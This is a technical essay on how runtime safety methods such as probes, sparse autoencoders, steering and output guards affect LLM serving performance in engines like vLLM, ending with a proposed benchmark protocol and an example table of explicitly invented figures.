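Losing speculative decoding may slow responses for users even when throughput doesn't change. *Speculative decoding*, a guide by the inference engine developer Modular, describes a benchmark of Llama-3.3-70B on vLLM. On one H100, throughput with speculative decoding levelled off at about 20 to 30 simultaneous requests, earlier than without it, but each output token still took about half as long. Modular suggests that coordinating the draft and target models adds overhead. Limited memory is another likely cause. The model's weights take up 141 GB in 16-bit precision, so they must have been compressed to fit on one 80 GB GPU, and even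 then they left little room for the KV cache. On two GPUs, speculative decoding also raised throughput, even at 50 simultaneous requests. A safety method that disabled it on the single GPU might not reduce the operator's capacity, but users would see text appear at about half the speed.

### Keeping speculative decoding on with fewer accepted drafts

Steering and guidance usually leave speculative decoding running but lower its acceptance rate. On a full server, this can make it slower than plain decoding, in which case the operator should turn it off. If compute is the only limit, a pass with three drafted tokens takes four times as long per request as a plain decoding step. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, that pass yields 2.95 tokens on average, which is 74% of plain decoding's speed. At a rate of 0.5, the speed falls to 47%.

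The same drop also hurts some pairs of models more than others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the draft model for Qwen3-8B had an acceptance rate of 81%, but each of its passes took about 37.5% as long as the target's. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 75% and 12.5%. The speed-up formula gives 1.41 for Qwen3-8B and 1.99 for Llama-3-70B. If a safety method lowered both acceptance rates to 60%, the speed-ups would fall to 1.02 and 1.58.

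Some engines adjust the draft length while they run. According to Modular, SGLang tracks the recent number of accepted tokens and switches between drafts of one, three and seven tokens, with a recorded CUDA graph for each length. It chooses one length for the whole batch, so a few steered requests with low acceptance could also shorten the drafts for the other requests. A test with only steered requests would not measure this slowdown.

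### Penalties that engineering can remove

Most of these penalties may come from prototype implementations. In LMSM, moving the probes from a Python hook into the CUDA graph recovered nearly all of the lost throughput. IBM's redesigned plug-in now keeps CUDA graphs on by default. The remaining loss is smaller for larger models, because the detector's work stays about the same while the model's grows. With 32 requests at a time, LMSM kept 96.4% of throughput on Qwen3-4B and 98.6% to 99.4% on Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

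But the 96.4% leaves out two losses. One is the wait for the first word. LMSM holds back the whole answer until the model finishes, so that a refusal can replace all of it. At 7 ms per token, the first word of a 1,000-token answer would appear after 7 seconds. This wait doesn't change throughput, so it doesn't appear in the benchmark.

LMSM also doesn't work with speculative decoding, which its baseline didn't use. If an operator had to give up a 1.61x speed-up from speculative decoding, as in the chat test with 32 requests, throughput would fall to 60% of its previous level instead of 96%.

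The loss of speculative decoding probably comes from the implementation, since probes leave the acceptance rate unchanged. But part of the wait follows from the safety policy. A service can release text sooner by checking more often, which LMSM's design allows, but it can't show a word immediately and still be able to withdraw it before the user sees it.

Better engineering can remove only part of a safety method's overhead. A perfect implementation would not have to wait for the CPU or run in eager execution, but it would still have to perform a sparse autoencoder's large matrix multiplications and keep the weights in memory. Blum and colleagues built their autoencoders into the CUDA graph, and five autoencoders still reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, switching off the autoencoders' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning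 their memory to the KV cache raised it by another 20%. A perfect implementation would also have to recompute keys and values after an exact redaction, and generate every candidate that best-of-N discards.

Engineering can reduce how often a service incurs such slowdowns. Blum and colleagues' system switches a method on or off in microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM to do so took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones. An operator could therefore keep an autoencoder off until it is needed.

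Developers also have to repeat this engineering. LMSM required separate adjustments for prefix caching, chunked prefill and two other vLLM features. It supports one version of vLLM and can't split a model across several GPUs. Each new optimisation may bring back a penalty until developers adapt the safety method to it.

### Falling prices

Another objection is that computation is becoming so cheap that these losses won't matter. If the cost of running a model of a given ability fell tenfold every year, about 12 weeks of falling prices would make up for a 40% loss of capacity, and about 16 months would make up for a 21-fold loss.

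This argument is good for a small service that keeps the same model, because adding 40% to a tiny bill is affordable. But a service that loses 40% of its capacity to a safety method needs 67% more GPUs to handle the same load, whatever a GPU costs. Competitors that don't use the method benefit from the same price cuts. The example also holds the model's ability constant. A service's bill may not shrink if it moves to stronger models or longer answers as prices fall.

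Part of any fall in prices would probably come from better serving software. A safety method that can't run with a new optimisation would miss that saving, so its relative penalty would grow. Lower prices also don't shorten the wait when a service holds back an answer until a guard has checked it.

### A minimal test

A fair test needs three runs on the same production engine, model and hardware:

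1. The engine runs with every optimisation that the operator would normally use, without the safety method.
2. The engine runs without the method and without the optimisations that the method disables.
3. The engine runs with the method.

The difference between the first two runs is the slowdown from losing the optimisations. Many papers report only the difference between the last two, which is the slowdown from the method's own work.

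The prompts should resemble real traffic, including its shared system prompts and long conversations, because random prompts leave the prefix cache nothing to reuse. The test should cover several loads, from a single request to a nearly full server. At each load, it should record the median and 99th percentile of both the time per output token and the time until the user sees the first token. The time to the first token has to include any time the service holds text back.

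A single capacity figure makes methods easier to compare. To measure it, the operator sets a delay limit, such as a first token within one second for 99% of requests, and raises the load until the server no longer meets it. Cache hit rate and acceptance rate then help explain any loss of capacity. If no suitable draft model exists yet, some test tools can accept drafts at a preset rate, which shows how much a lower acceptance rate would reduce capacity.

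When total times are compared, variation in answer length can be mistaken for an effect of the safety method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, small numerical differences made the average answer to the same prompts vary by 9% between batch sizes, from 674 to 737 tokens, even with greedy decoding and no speculative decoding. Fixing the answer length isolates the time per token, and a second run with natural lengths shows the effect on users.

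The test should also use mixed traffic, with only some requests using the method, and report results for the others separately. The next table gives an example of such a report, with all figures invented. The method changes the start of the system prompt for 10% of requests and lowers their acceptance rate from 0.75 to 0.45. The busy server receives 20 requests per second.

| Measure (invented figures) | Method off | 10% of requests use it, all requests | Requests that do not use it |
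|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token, light load | 60 ms | 62 ms | 60 ms |
| 99th-percentile time to first token, light load | 140 ms | 210 ms | 140 ms |
| Median time to first token, busy server | 180 ms | 200 ms | 195 ms |
| 99th-percentile time to first token, busy server | 900 ms | 1,900 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Median time per output token, busy server | 14 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| 99th-percentile time per output token, busy server | 22 ms | 31 ms | 27 ms |
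| Cache hit rate | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Requests per second within the one-second limit | 21 | 17 | – |

A developer could report only the median delay at light load, which is 2 ms, but the operator would need 24% more servers to handle the same traffic within the limit. On the busy server, even requests that don't use the method wait longer, because they queue behind the extra prefills.

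The test should also check that the method still works in a shared batch. Zhang and colleagues removed the code that ties each detector's stored values to the right request and clears them for new ones. Under one policy, 904 of 1,704 decisions then changed, and the server released 878 answers that it had previously refused. A speed test would have missed this fault. Sending the same prompt twice among other traffic can expose such errors. However, even with the correct code, the two copies received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of cases, because the other requests in a batch slightly change the GPU's arithmetic. In a slower mode of vLLM that removes this effect, all 5,964 pairs agreed.
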